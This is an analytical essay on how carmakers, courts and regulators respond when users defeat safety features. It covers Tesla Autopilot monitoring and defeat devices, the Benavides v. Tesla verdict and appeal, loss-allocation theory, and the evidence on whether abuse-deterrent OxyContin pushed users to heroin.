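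The remedy also addresses inattention. Larger warnings help a driver whose attention has drifted, and suspensions deter one who keeps ignoring the warnings. A driver whose device prevents the warnings from appearing will neither see the larger text nor accumulate strikes. The test with the obscured camera comes closest to addressing circumvention, but even that is ambiguous because a camera can be blocked by accident.

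NHTSA established only that the monitoring was too weak for ordinary drivers, so it would be wrong to cite the recall as a finding that a car is defective if a determined owner can fool it. But a monitor that accepts inadequate signals from an inattentive driver is usually easy to fool on purpose too, so fixing that weakness may also reduce deliberate misuse.

### Selling the means of defeat

NHTSA responded to deliberate circumvention by acting against a seller. In June 2018 it sent a cease-and-desist letter over the Autopilot Buddy, a weight that clipped onto a Tesla's steering wheel and stopped the reminders to hold the wheel. The letter ended sales of that product, but imitations stayed on the market, according to Electrek.

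Stopping a seller can keep defeat devices from thousands of drivers without adding warnings for attentive ones. But the legal tools are limited. The federal ban on disabling safety equipment applies to businesses such as manufacturers, dealers and repair shops, but not to owners working on their own cars. It also covers only equipment that a carmaker installed to meet a federal safety standard, and in 2018 no such standard required a driver monitor.

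A regulator can easily identify the purpose of a weight moulded to fit a Tesla's steering wheel. It is harder with the doll's heads that Wired's Zeyi Yang reported on in June 2026, because someone might really want a small celebrity head on the dashboard. The heads are about the size of a ping-pong ball, and Chinese online shops sell them for $20 to $50 as "travel companions" or "dashboard decorations". The customer reviews make their use clearer than the product names do, with buyers discussing looking at phones, eating and napping, Electrek reports.

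One owner told Wired that he used a head for 250 miles of a 400-mile trip and went 30 minutes without an interruption, according to InsideEVs. Neither outlet says how many heads the shops have sold. Other drivers use small screens or lenticular prints, whose image changes with the viewing angle. Some of the screens show blinking eyes, so their makers have already prepared for a camera that rejects a motionless face.

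### Asleep on the highway

That same summer, people in British Columbia filmed or reported several Tesla drivers who appeared to be asleep. On 5 July, a family on the Trans-Canada Highway filmed a driver slumped to one side in a car travelling at about 100 km/h, with two children asleep inside. The police began an investigation, according to CTV News' *Video of Tesla driver seemingly asleep on B.C. highway prompts RCMP investigation* (2026).

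Lambert (2026), in *Tesla driver caught asleep at 100 km/h*, blames the driver's large sunglasses. According to Tesla's manual, the camera-based monitoring will not activate if sunglasses or a hat cover the driver's eyes, the light is poor, or something covers the camera. His explanation is plausible, but only the car's data could confirm it. If he is right, the driver may have defeated the camera without meaning to.

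On 11 August, two witnesses in North Vancouver filmed a woman with her eyes closed behind the wheel of a Tesla and offered to testify. B.C. RCMP's *Two witnesses help police ticket sleeping Tesla driver on Highway #1* (2026) reports that officers traced her from the video. She was fined $368, according to CKPGToday's *B.C. woman fined for sleeping as Tesla drove on major highway* (2026). On 27 August, an officer in Langley on the way to a priority call diverted to stop a Tesla whose driver had his eyes closed and both hands off the wheel, according to B.C. RCMP's *Video shows police diverting from another call* (2026).

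The three incidents matter mainly because a sleeping driver is the easiest case in which to establish foreseeability. Tesla's engineers had considered the possibility before NHTSA closed its first investigation, almost ten years before these incidents. Other people on the road raised the alarm in all three, and when passing motorists have to do this, the monitor is performing its main function poorly. Three incidents can't show how common sleeping at the wheel is, and nobody has reported finding a defeat device in any of the cars.

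Tesla has not consistently moved towards stricter monitoring. It added the strikeout in 2016 and later the camera, which has been the main monitor for Full Self-Driving since 2024. But in August 2025 there were public statements that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and that development was heading towards fewer "nags". In a separate NHTSA investigation, Topka (2025), the director of the agency's defects office, asked Tesla whether new functionality was related to those statements. Fewer reminders could mean fewer false alarms, which would remove one motive for buying a weight, or they could mean that the car tolerates longer lapses. Electrek also says that Tesla's official videos promote misuse of Full Self-Driving. If they do, it would be harder for Tesla to claim that it could not foresee the misuse.

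### When a trick becomes foreseeable

A carmaker that had never heard of steering-wheel weights could plausibly call their first use unforeseeable, but it can't say the same once a shop starts selling them, because the *Wheels* court defined foreseeability partly by past experience. Every carmaker that used steering-wheel sensors had reason to know about the weights by June 2018 at the latest, when the national regulator publicly ordered a seller to stop selling them.

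The recall applied this reasoning to inattention. It covered "all versions" of Tesla's automatic steering before the update, including those in cars whose monitoring NHTSA had accepted in 2017. Seven more years of crashes had shown how drivers behaved in those cars, and a safeguard that had seemed reasonable in theory no longer did. The cars had not become easier to misuse, and if anything Tesla's updates in the meantime had made them stricter.

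Sales figures for defeat devices would help to decide whether their use is common enough to count as ordinary abuse. If shops had sold 200 weights to the owners of two million cars (the numbers here are invented), the carmaker could compare the buyers to the few extreme overloaders whom the *Wheels* court was willing to disregard. If shops had sold 20,000, or one for every hundred cars, the carmaker could hardly call the practice unforeseeable. Sales figures would miss devices that people make at home, and would include those that buyers try once and leave in the glovebox.

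It makes more sense to ask whether the carmaker could foresee the kind of trick than whether it could foresee the exact object, because otherwise it could excuse itself whenever drivers used a new object. Tesla could say that nobody predicted a miniature Dwayne Johnson, but drivers had tried to fool the camera with photographs soon after it was introduced, according to InsideEVs, so Tesla knew that people would show it false faces.

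The category has to be narrow enough, though, to describe a method that engineers can test. A carmaker can put twenty objects with faces in front of a camera before selling the car. If the category were as broad as "drivers will try to fool the sensor," which is true of every sensor, the carmaker would have to anticipate even the most elaborate attack by the day of sale, and it can't test every possible deception.

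### Monitoring, updating and recalling

If new knowledge can make an old design inadequate, a carmaker still has to find out after the sale how people are defeating the monitor, decide whether the risk justifies a change, and tell the regulator and owners if the risk amounts to a safety defect.

A carmaker can easily find out about defeat devices on open sale, because it can buy them and try them in its own cars. Driver inattention is harder to detect. EA22002 identified crashes on Autopilot that Tesla's data link had not reported to the company. If the law counted only what a carmaker knew, the carmaker that looked least would have the best defence. The more sensible standard is what the carmaker would have known if it had made a reasonable effort to look.

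Carmakers and NHTSA disagree more about updates. In 2021 Tesla changed how Autopilot responded to emergency vehicles without calling the change a recall. NHTSA asked for the technical or legal basis for that decision, and reminded Tesla that a manufacturer must start a recall once it determines that its cars have a safety defect. Teslarati defended the update as proactive and unrelated to any defect. In RQ24009, NHTSA also asked why Tesla had left two updates out of the recall, one to reduce crashes on wet roads and another for turn lanes at high speed.

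Teslarati has a point that carmakers would have a reason to improve their cars less often if every safety improvement counted as an admission of a defect. But a recall requires the carmaker to describe the defect, notify owners and report how many cars it has fixed. NHTSA can then check whether the remedy works and whether the carmaker has quietly weakened it. With an ordinary update, owners may never learn that the earlier software was dangerous, and the carmaker can easily reverse the change. The recall label should depend on whether the old software posed an unreasonable risk, which is also what triggers the legal duty.

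### An endless race

Carmakers can object that this commits them to a race they can't win. People used weights to defeat Tesla's wheel sensor, and photographs and then doll's heads to defeat its camera. Electrek wants Tesla to check for signs of life and to compare the face with the position of the driver's body. A screen with blinking eyes might pass the first check, though probably not the second, and sellers would then try to defeat the second. Every new check also risks interrupting honest drivers.

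Carmakers and device sellers do keep responding to each other, but a duty to respond to known tricks doesn't require the carmaker to stop them all. It only has to make changes whose benefit outweighs their cost and the annoyance to other drivers. The carmaker also has an advantage, because one update can reach two million cars while each cheating driver has to buy a new device. Sellers can copy a successful design quickly, so the advantage may last only months, but some drivers will give up each time their device stops working. The duty is hardest to justify when few drivers use a trick and only a much more intrusive monitor could detect it.

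A carmaker can also limit where the system works, as the NTSB recommended in 2017. This reduces its need to keep up with new defeat devices. A weight that imitates a hand or a doll that imitates a face can fool driver monitoring, but it can't get around a limit based on the type of road. If Autopilot would not start on unsuitable roads, neither inattentive drivers nor those with defeat devices could use it there. NHTSA had described the defect as a mismatch between weak monitoring and permissive operation, so Tesla could have corrected either one. In the recall it mostly strengthened the monitoring. Restricting the roads would also have taken the feature away from attentive drivers, including many who had paid for it and used it on those roads without trouble.

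## Dividing responsibility between maker and user after a crash

A recall requires a carmaker to repair its cars but not to compensate people who have already been hurt. Those people have to sue, and a court then decides whether the maker must pay as well as the driver, and how much. *Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash on a road where Tesla instructed owners in its manual not to use Autopilot's steering but did not prevent them from using it. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put two-thirds of the fault on the driver and still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

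### How courts divide a loss

A court first looks for cause in fact, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defect. If a driver would have hit the same pedestrian in any car, a weak driver monitor did not cause the injury. The injured person only has to show that the defect more likely than not caused the harm. In Florida, if the probability is no better than even, the judge must rule for the maker. The defect must be a substantial cause, but it doesn't have to be the only cause or the main one.

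A maker whose defect contributed to a crash can still argue that the driver's conduct was a superseding cause, a later act so independent that it relieves the maker of responsibility. Whether the argument succeeds usually depends on whether the maker could have foreseen the act. A maker can easily foresee a driver glancing at a phone, but much less easily a thief stealing the car and driving it into a crowd. The victims' lawyers in *Benavides* argued that only "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre" conduct would excuse Tesla altogether.

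Under comparative fault, the jury divides the blame into percentages. In Florida, each defendant generally pays only its own percentage, and the jury can assign a share to someone who isn't a defendant, as it did with the driver in *Benavides*. Superseding cause matters less than it used to because a judge who can let the jury put most of the blame on the driver has less reason to excuse the maker completely.

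### Who could have avoided it most cheaply?

Assigning percentages of fault means judging how badly each side behaved. Guido Calabresi, an American law professor who later became a federal judge, proposed focusing on future accidents instead. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that a loss should fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost, because that party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the accidents they prevent. In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff emphasized who is best placed to compare those costs and act on the result.

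The second version matters for driver assistance because the person with the cheapest precaution may not take it. In an invented example, phone-related crashes on unsuitable roads cost an average of $100 per car over its life. The driver can prevent them by putting the phone in the glovebox, at a cost of $5 in inconvenience. The maker can prevent 60% of them by blocking the system on those roads, at a cost of $30 per car. The driver seems to be the cheapest avoider by far.

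But suppose only one driver in five puts the phone away, even when drivers know they will have to pay for a crash. If drivers bear the loss, the total cost per car is $80 in crashes plus $1 in inconvenience, or $81. If the maker bears it, the total is $40 in crashes plus $30 for the restriction, or $70, even if no driver puts the phone away. Holding the maker liable therefore costs less unless about a third or more of drivers respond to the threat of liability.

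Dividing the loss can weaken the maker's incentive to add the restriction. If the maker pays a third of the $100 loss while its design is defective, and nothing once it adds the restriction, then adding it saves the maker about $33, slightly more than the $30 it costs. If the maker's share is a quarter, the restriction saves it only $25, so it will leave the restriction out.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

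George McGee bought a 2019 Model S partly for his 100-mile drive between Boca Raton and Key Largo. On 25 April 2019 he was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road, with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control would not go faster than 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and took the car up to 62 mph while Autopilot kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached to the floor for it.

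The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, Naibel Benavides, a 22-year-old student, died and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence on both sides. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at the speed he was driving. He also knew that the car would not stop at stop signs. About 66 seconds before the impact, the display had shown a message that cruise control would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. But the car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, yet it sounded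 no warning and did not brake.

McGee's earlier use of Autopilot also counted against both him and Tesla. In three months, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for ignoring its warnings. Each lock-out was supposed to last for the rest of the drive, but he often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot on again. On average he had it running again in two and a half minutes. He had already been locked out once on the day of the crash, and one more chime would have locked him out again. Tesla's system had recorded all this without restricting him further.

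### What the judge sent to the jury

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the case without a trial, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. In June 2025 she refused to do so for the two main claims, defective design and inadequate warnings. A judge must interpret the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour at this stage, so she decided only that a reasonable jury could find a defect.

Tesla's monitor measured turning force on the steering wheel. Tesla argued that slow warnings could not have mattered, because the sensor had detected McGee's hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds. Bloom replied that a driver who had his hands on the wheel but was not paying attention was "precisely the problem". Mary Cummings, an expert on the safety of autonomous systems, could therefore tell the jury that a camera watching the driver's face would have worked better.

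Whether a camera would have prevented this crash depends on how long McGee was looking down. If he had looked down for the full 11 seconds, a camera that warned him after five seconds, the limit that UN Regulation 171 later set, would have left him six seconds, or about 545 feet, which is enough to stop from 62 mph. If he had looked down only for the last three seconds, the camera would not have warned him before the crash.

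The victims' other design expert, forensic engineer Alan Moore, proposed a one-week suspension after a lock-out, similar to the one Tesla introduced with its 2023 recall. Tesla objected that longer suspensions would have changed the timing of all McGee's earlier lock-outs, so nobody could know whether he would have had Autopilot that day. Bloom called this persuasive but left it to the jury. The objection is weak if every lock-out leads to a suspension, because McGee would then have started the day suspended, been suspended by the lock-out earlier in the drive before he reached the junction, or been more careful because of the threat. The objection is stronger if it takes three lock-outs to trigger a suspension. The ruling describes Moore's proposal both ways.

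Moore had weak evidence that suspensions change behaviour. It consisted of undocumented conversations with Tesla owners, which he called an empirical study. Bloom agreed with Tesla that they were not one, but she admitted Moore's opinion as that of an experienced engineer. She added that Tesla could hardly deny the benefit of a policy it had since adopted.

The claim about unsuitable roads was simpler. According to the manual, Autopilot's steering was for highways and limited-access roads, and Card Sound Road was neither. The car could detect this, since it had capped its speed there for that reason. Tesla replied that the driver decides where to use a Level 2 system, and that in 2019 only General Motors could restrict such a system by road, in a hands-free product that needed more safeguards. Bloom held that following industry practice is evidence of a sound design but isn't conclusive.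 Tesla already blocked drivers from using the feature with a door open or a seat belt unfastened, so it had not left every decision to them.

A road restriction would certainly have turned Autopilot off before the crash, but the victims still had to show that McGee would then have watched the road. Both experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in any car, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. It is still reasonable to infer that a driver who has to steer is less willing to bend down to the floor at 62 mph. McGee testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

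Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim because nothing suggested that McGee's car differed from Tesla's intended design. Bloom also dismissed the claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented Autopilot, because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said.

### The verdict in figures

The jury put the compensatory damages, which cover the victims' losses, at $129 million. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a public-interest law firm that supports Tesla on appeal, cites its finding that McGee was 67% at fault. That left 33% for Tesla:

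- McGee's share: 0.67 × $129 million = $86.43 million
- Tesla's share: 0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. This brought Tesla's total to $242.57 million.

Florida normally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, and the two sides disagree about which figure to triple. The trial court used the full $129 million, which gives a limit of $387 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade groups, uses Tesla's share, which gives $127.71 million. It points out that under the trial court's method, a defendant who is 1% responsible for a $1 million loss could owe $10,000 in compensation and $3 million in punishment. The Chamber also argues that the US Constitution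 may allow no more than the compensatory amount. The possible results for Tesla are far apart:

| Result on appeal | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment stands | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Limit of three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Punitive damages equal to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| No punitive damages | $42.57m | None | $42.57m |
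| Tesla not liable | None | None | Nothing |

### The arguments on appeal

Electrek reports that Bloom upheld the judgment on 20 February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, where the case is No. 26-10858. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the case as pending after the Chamber filed its brief in July.

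Tesla's supporters argue first that McGee overrode the system. The Chamber writes that he overrode "every safety feature" of the car, which goes further than the facts both sides accepted before trial. They agreed that McGee had pressed the accelerator by no more than 20% and that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree. They disputed only whether pressing the pedal had disabled Autopilot's speed control and the emergency braking. The victims' lawyers told the trial court that Autopilot was still controlling the car's movement. This argument has some force, because a car that keeps steering after it has stopped braking makes it easier for a driver to look away at the wrong time. A driver who floors the pedal has a weaker case. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports such a case in Texas, where a Model 3 crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old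 woman.

The Chamber next argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Under Florida law, a design is judged by the technology available when the maker built the product, and Tesla had commissioned night-time tests of three other makers' cars to support the argument. This is a good answer to the claim that the car should have braked for the Tahoe, but a weaker one to the claim about roads, because General Motors already restricted its system to suitable ones. A GM car would not have steered for McGee while he looked for his phone, though he could still have driven into the Tahoe by hand.

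The Chamber also argues that makers are not insurers of everyone their products injure. It says Tesla would have faced less risk of lawsuits had it left Autopilot out, so the verdict punishes innovation. The victims' lawyers had argued before trial that they weren't asking for a perfect car, only a "far less deadly one", and that makers must guard against foreseeable carelessness. Nobody would expect a car without Autopilot to have a driver monitor, because Autopilot creates the need for one, just as a saw's blade creates the need for a guard.

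### A case that went Tesla's way

Jeremy Banner died in 2019 when his Tesla Model 3 drove under a truck. In the lawsuit over his death, *Tesla v. Banner*, the trial judge allowed a claim for punitive damages. A Florida appeals court reversed that decision in February 2025, finding that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse.

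The Washington Legal Foundation and the Chamber argue that *Banner* rules out punitive damages in *Benavides* too. Judge Bloom thought the evidence was different. The *Banner* court ruled at an earlier stage of its case, and it apparently had no evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other makers had avoided it, or that Tesla could have done the same. In *Benavides*, the NTSB had recommended restricting the roads where Autopilot could be used, and Tesla's own expert admitted that Tesla could have done this. *Banner* did not decide whether Autopilot was defective, so even if the Eleventh Circuit follows it, Tesla could still owe its $42.57 million share of the compensatory damages.

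Neither case is a good guide to what a typical victim receives. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla's crash cases seldom reach a jury because courts often dismiss them or Tesla settles. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that Tesla settled another such lawsuit in September 2026.

### If McGee had used a steering-wheel weight

In *Benavides*, the driver, McGee, overrode the speed control and stopped paying attention. He did not fit a device to fool the monitor. He came closest to circumvention when he restarted the car to end a lock-out, using only the gear selector. That history did not stop the claim, and the victims' experts used it to show that Tesla's lock-outs were too weak and that Tesla had the data to know it.

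Suppose instead that he had hung a weight on the steering wheel. The monitor would have registered a hand throughout, so the victims would have had no lock-outs to show the jury and no record that should have alerted Tesla to this driver. Moore's one-week suspension would have been useless for the same reason. To prove cause in fact, the victims would have had to show that a monitor feasible in 2019 would have rejected the weight. A camera might have done so, since a weight imitates only a hand. The claim about roads would have been just as strong, because the weight doesn't affect which road the car is on.

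Tesla would then have argued that the weight was a superseding cause. Buying a device to disable a warning is much more deliberate than dropping a phone, and a New York court might well have ended the claim about the monitor under *Robinson*, the case of the hole in the safety gate. But Florida's test for a defective design includes use that the maker could reasonably foresee. Ten months before the crash, NHTSA had publicly ordered a seller of such weights to stop selling them, so Tesla would have struggled to call their use bizarre. A Florida judge would probably have let a jury decide whether the weight was a superseding cause, at least for the claim about roads.

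The jury would almost certainly have blamed McGee more. If it had put 90% of the fault on him, Tesla's share of the same $129 million would have fallen to $12.9 million. Punitive damages would also have been harder to justify without the record of lock-outs, unless there was evidence that Tesla knew weights were common and ignored them.

### Why an injured bystander changes the balance

Lowering Tesla's share because of the driver's misconduct seems fair between Tesla and McGee, but it is harsh on Angulo and the Benavides family. They would have to collect $116.1 million from McGee instead of $86.43 million, and few drivers have that much money or insurance. Under this approach, victims recover less from the only party likely to be able to pay when the driver's misconduct is worse.

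The same rule would have been easier to defend if McGee had been the one injured. Under the Florida law that applied in 2019, he would have recovered a third of his losses from Tesla. Since 2023, someone more than half at fault for their own injury generally recovers nothing in Florida. But Angulo and Benavides were standing beside a parked car and had no control over how McGee used Autopilot.

On Calabresi's approach, this leaves only the driver and the maker as candidates to bear the loss. Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds McGee was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash, and looking up would have taken no effort. Over the previous three months, however, 23 lock-outs had failed to change his behaviour, while Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on that road with technology the car already had. It is therefore better for Tesla to bear at least part of the loss, and this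 would be true even if McGee had used a weight to defeat the monitor. But the same argument would not justify holding Tesla responsible for the monitor's failure to detect a weight if the only monitor able to do so cost more than the crashes it prevented.

Lawmakers can protect bystanders while still holding the driver partly responsible. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a driver's misconduct does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes to someone else. If those rules had applied, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $129 million in compensation. It would have had to recover McGee's share from him, and would have borne the risk that he couldn't pay.

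This protection applies only if the car is found defective, and the Chamber's warning about insurers deserves some weight here. A jury that sees a dead student, a driver who can't pay and a wealthy carmaker may be tempted to find a defect so that someone pays. The bystander's innocence is a good reason to make the maker of a defective car pay the driver's share, but it isn't evidence that the car was defective.

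## Judging a safety feature by its results across all users

A jury in a case like *Benavides* judges a product by one crash, but a regulator can judge it by whether total harm fell across everyone who uses it, including the many who never try to defeat its safety feature. By that standard, one user defeating the feature proves very little.

To judge a safety feature by its results across all users, the regulator has to track people as well as products. When a maker adds a safety feature, some people who would have misused the product give up, some get round the feature, and others switch to something else, which may be worse.

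Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people misuse a painkiller and 10 of them die each year. The maker introduces a tablet that is harder to misuse, and 400 of them stop misusing it. If all 400 give up drugs, deaths fall from 10 to 6. But if 100 of the 400 switch to a drug four times as deadly, 4 of them die each year, and the total is still 10. The benefit disappears once the share of the 400 who switch, multiplied by the new drug's death rate relative to the painkiller's, reaches 1 (here, a quarter times four). A survey covering only the painkiller would show a 40% drop in misuse in both cases.

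### Four kinds of evidence about a tablet

Opioid painkillers are the most complete real example. OxyContin, which Purdue Pharma introduced in 1996, releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours if the patient swallows the tablet whole. Crushing the original tablet released the whole dose at once, so people who wanted a high crushed it and swallowed, snorted or injected it. Drug makers have since developed abuse-deterrent tablets. Some resist crushing or turn to gel when wet, while others contain an irritant, or a second drug that blocks the high if someone crushes the tablet.

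In *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids* (2015), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it assesses opioid painkillers designed to deter abuse. "Abuse" here means taking a drug on purpose, even once, for its psychological or physical effect instead of for treatment. The FDA says that abuse-deterrent "does not mean that there is no risk of abuse", only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise be. A painkiller has to deliver its opioid to the patient, so nobody can make one that is impossible to abuse. As of 2015, no technology had proved able to deter the most common method, swallowing several intact tablets.

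The FDA wants four categories of evidence:

1. **Laboratory studies** measure how much effort it takes to defeat the tablet with household tools and solvents.
2. **Pharmacokinetic studies** measure how fast the drug enters the blood after someone has tampered with the tablet.
3. **Human abuse potential studies** ask experienced drug users how much they like the result.
4. **Postmarketing studies** examine whether abuse, addiction, overdose and death fell once the tablet was on sale.

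The first category resembles the resistance tests for safes and computer systems. The third measures something those tests leave out, which is whether a successful defeat is still worth the trouble. Volunteers rate their liking for the drug from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. If a volunteer's peak rating is *c* for the ordinary drug and *t* for the tampered deterrent version, the reduction is:

(c − t) / (c − 50) × 100%

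A volunteer who rates the ordinary drug 90 and the deterrent version 70 has a reduction of 20 out of a possible 40 points, or 50%. The main analysis compares average ratings, which can hide how many volunteers had no reduction. Suppose 40 volunteers in 100 are neutral about the deterrent version and the other 60 like it as much as the ordinary drug. The average reduction is 40%, which would meet a maker's target of 30% even though most volunteers liked the drug no less. The FDA therefore recommends a second analysis, which can test whether more than half of the volunteers each reached the target.

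Only the fourth category deals with results across all users. The FDA sets no figure for a "meaningful" reduction, because the alternatives on the market keep changing. It does warn makers about substitution. If a tablet deters snorting but not injecting, people who used to snort the drug may start to inject it, which carries a greater risk of infection.

### Fewer people misused OxyContin

Purdue began selling a reformulated OxyContin in 2010 and stopped shipping the old version to pharmacies that August. The new tablet was harder to crush and formed a gel in water. It worked the same way for patients who swallowed it whole, so they lost little by the change.

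Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, report that OxyContin misuse, as measured by a national household survey, fell by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Some users found ways to defeat the new tablet and shared them online, but the methods took time and most people apparently did not use them.

There is also evidence that the change discouraged beginners. A study summarised in *Interventions to Reduce Opioid Use in Youth At-Risk and in Treatment* found that new cases of non-medical OxyContin use among people aged 12 to 21 fell by half between 2010 and 2012, while new misuse of other prescription opioids showed no such fall. This difference makes it more likely that the new tablet was responsible, but it doesn't show how many of those young people started on another drug instead.

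If the standard were how well the tablet resisted defeat, the reformulation would be a success.

### The shift to heroin

Heroin deaths in the United States had been fairly stable for a decade, then rose from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people between 2010 and 2014. The timing suggests that people who could no longer crush OxyContin turned to heroin, but this is weak evidence because opioid policy was also changing in the same period. Florida was closing its "pill mills", clinics that sold opioid prescriptions freely, and other states were starting to monitor prescriptions.

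Alpert and her co-authors needed a comparison group, but the OxyContin tablet had changed everywhere at once, so they compared states with different rates of misuse. Before 2010, the share of people who misused OxyContin in a year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. If the new tablet pushed people towards heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most in the states where misuse had been most common.

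Until 2010, heroin deaths followed nearly the same path in states with high and low OxyContin misuse. In 2011 they began rising faster in the high-misuse states, and the gap grew in each of the next two years. For every extra percentage point of earlier misuse, a state had about 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 in 2013. By this estimate, the difference in earlier misuse between Illinois and Rhode Island would correspond to about 2.2 more deaths per 100,000. The national average before the change was about 1 per 100,000.

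Each extra percentage point of earlier misuse was also associated with a 0.8-point larger fall in OxyContin misuse. Dividing 2.5 by 0.8 gives 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each percentage point by which the new tablet reduced misuse. One per cent of 100,000 is 1,000, so this is roughly three extra heroin deaths a year for every 1,000 people who stopped misusing OxyContin.

The result held when the researchers left out Florida and when they accounted for prescription monitoring and other state policies. Misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise in heroin deaths, but misuse of painkillers in general did not. Cocaine deaths showed little sign of the same pattern. A general worsening of drug problems in those states is therefore an unlikely explanation.

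Alpert and colleagues' most quoted figure, that the reformulation could account for as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths per head between 2010 and 2013, is less reliable. Heroin deaths per head rose by 101% over that period, and the model predicts a rise of only 21% without the reformulation. But that prediction is for a hypothetical state where nobody had misused OxyContin, and Alpert and colleagues acknowledge that no such state existed.

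Overdose deaths from all drugs matter most for judging the net effect, but the evidence on them is the weakest. The researchers found no statistically significant change. Most of their estimates suggest that deaths from ordinary prescription opioids fell while deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids such as fentanyl rose, but the estimates are imprecise. Their conclusion that substitution "completely unraveled the benefits" is too strong, because their data are compatible with a moderate net benefit or harm as well as with no net change.

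*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) reached a similar conclusion. An earlier version found that "each prevented opioid death was replaced with a heroin death", according to Axios' *Making opioids harder to abuse led to a spike in heroin overdoses* (2018).

*The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*, however, describes the findings on policy changes and heroin as mixed, and cites research that dates the switch to heroin to before 2010. Alpert and her co-authors also see a slight rise from 2007, but they argue that it can't explain why the trend changed so sharply in 2010.

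In a small survey, researchers asked 153 people who had used OxyContin how they responded to the new tablet. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, and 70% of that third had moved to heroin, which is about 35 people, or just under a quarter of the whole sample. Only 3% said they had stopped abusing drugs. The sample came from people in treatment for addiction, so it provides little evidence about casual users who lost interest because they found the new tablet annoying.

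### Why the FDA's advisers split their vote

The FDA had required Purdue to find out whether the new tablet reduced abuse and its consequences in the community, and FDA records list overdose, death and addiction among those consequences. Purdue's four studies reached the agency's outside advisers in September 2020, ten years after the change. MDedge, a medical news site, reported the results:

| Study | Size | Result | Assessment |
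|---|---|---|---|
| People assessed for drug problems | 66,897 assessments | Injecting and snorting of OxyContin down by up to 52% against other opioids | The evidence most advisers relied on |
| Calls to poison centres | 308,465 calls | Intentional exposures down by up to 28% | FDA: cause unclear |
| People entering treatment | 63,528 people | OxyContin abuse down by up to 27% against other opioids | FDA: mixed, not compelling |
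| Insurance claims | 297,836 patients on OxyContin and 659,673 on other opioids | No evidence of an effect on overdoses | FDA: net public health benefit unclear |

Studies found less benefit the more they looked at users' health and behaviour rather than the tablet itself. The advisers voted 20 to 7, with one abstention, that the reformulation had reduced snorting and injecting. Only two thought it had reduced overall abuse of OxyContin, and only one thought it had reduced overdoses. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter, reports that the FDA's reviewers wrote that it was "unclear" whether the change had "a net public health benefit".

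Purdue answered that overdoses did fall among patients who had prescriptions for OxyContin alone. The FDA's staff accepted this but pointed out that few patients used OxyContin without another opioid, according to Bloomberg News' *Reformulated OxyContin's benefit against abuse remains unclear a decade later* (2020). Purdue's figure may well be right for that group, but it doesn't show what happened to everyone else.

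The results were weak partly because a tablet that resists crushing directly hinders only people who tamper with it. *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems* (2020), the consumer group Public Citizen's testimony to the advisers, divides users into patients in pain, people who misuse opioids without tampering with them, and people who regularly tamper. According to *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, most opioid-related deaths in Canada did not involve snorting or injecting oral opioids. Even a perfect barrier to tampering could therefore have prevented only a minority of the deaths there.

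The comparison groups were weak as well. Some doctors may have given the new tablet only to patients they considered at risk, which would make it look worse than it was. A study of Xtampza ER, another deterrent form of oxycodone, may show the same distortion. *Postmarketing Analysis of Misuse, Abuse, and Diversion of Xtampza ER* (Severtson, Kreider and colleagues, 2020) compared calls to poison centres per prescription. The rate for long-acting opioids without deterrent properties was 2.5 times that of Xtampza, and the rate for other deterrent opioids was 5.2 times. The other deterrent opioids therefore had about twice the rate of opioids with no protection, more likely because different kinds of patients were taking them than because the tablets themselves were worse.

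Rates per prescription also count only what happens with the product. Someone who gives up Xtampza for heroin improves its figures.

### How Opana ER made injecting more common

In 2012 Endo Pharmaceuticals replaced Opana ER, a long-acting form of the opioid oxymorphone, with a version intended to be harder to snort or inject. The FDA approved the new tablet but refused to let Endo label it as abuse-deterrent, because the data did not show that it would meaningfully reduce abuse.

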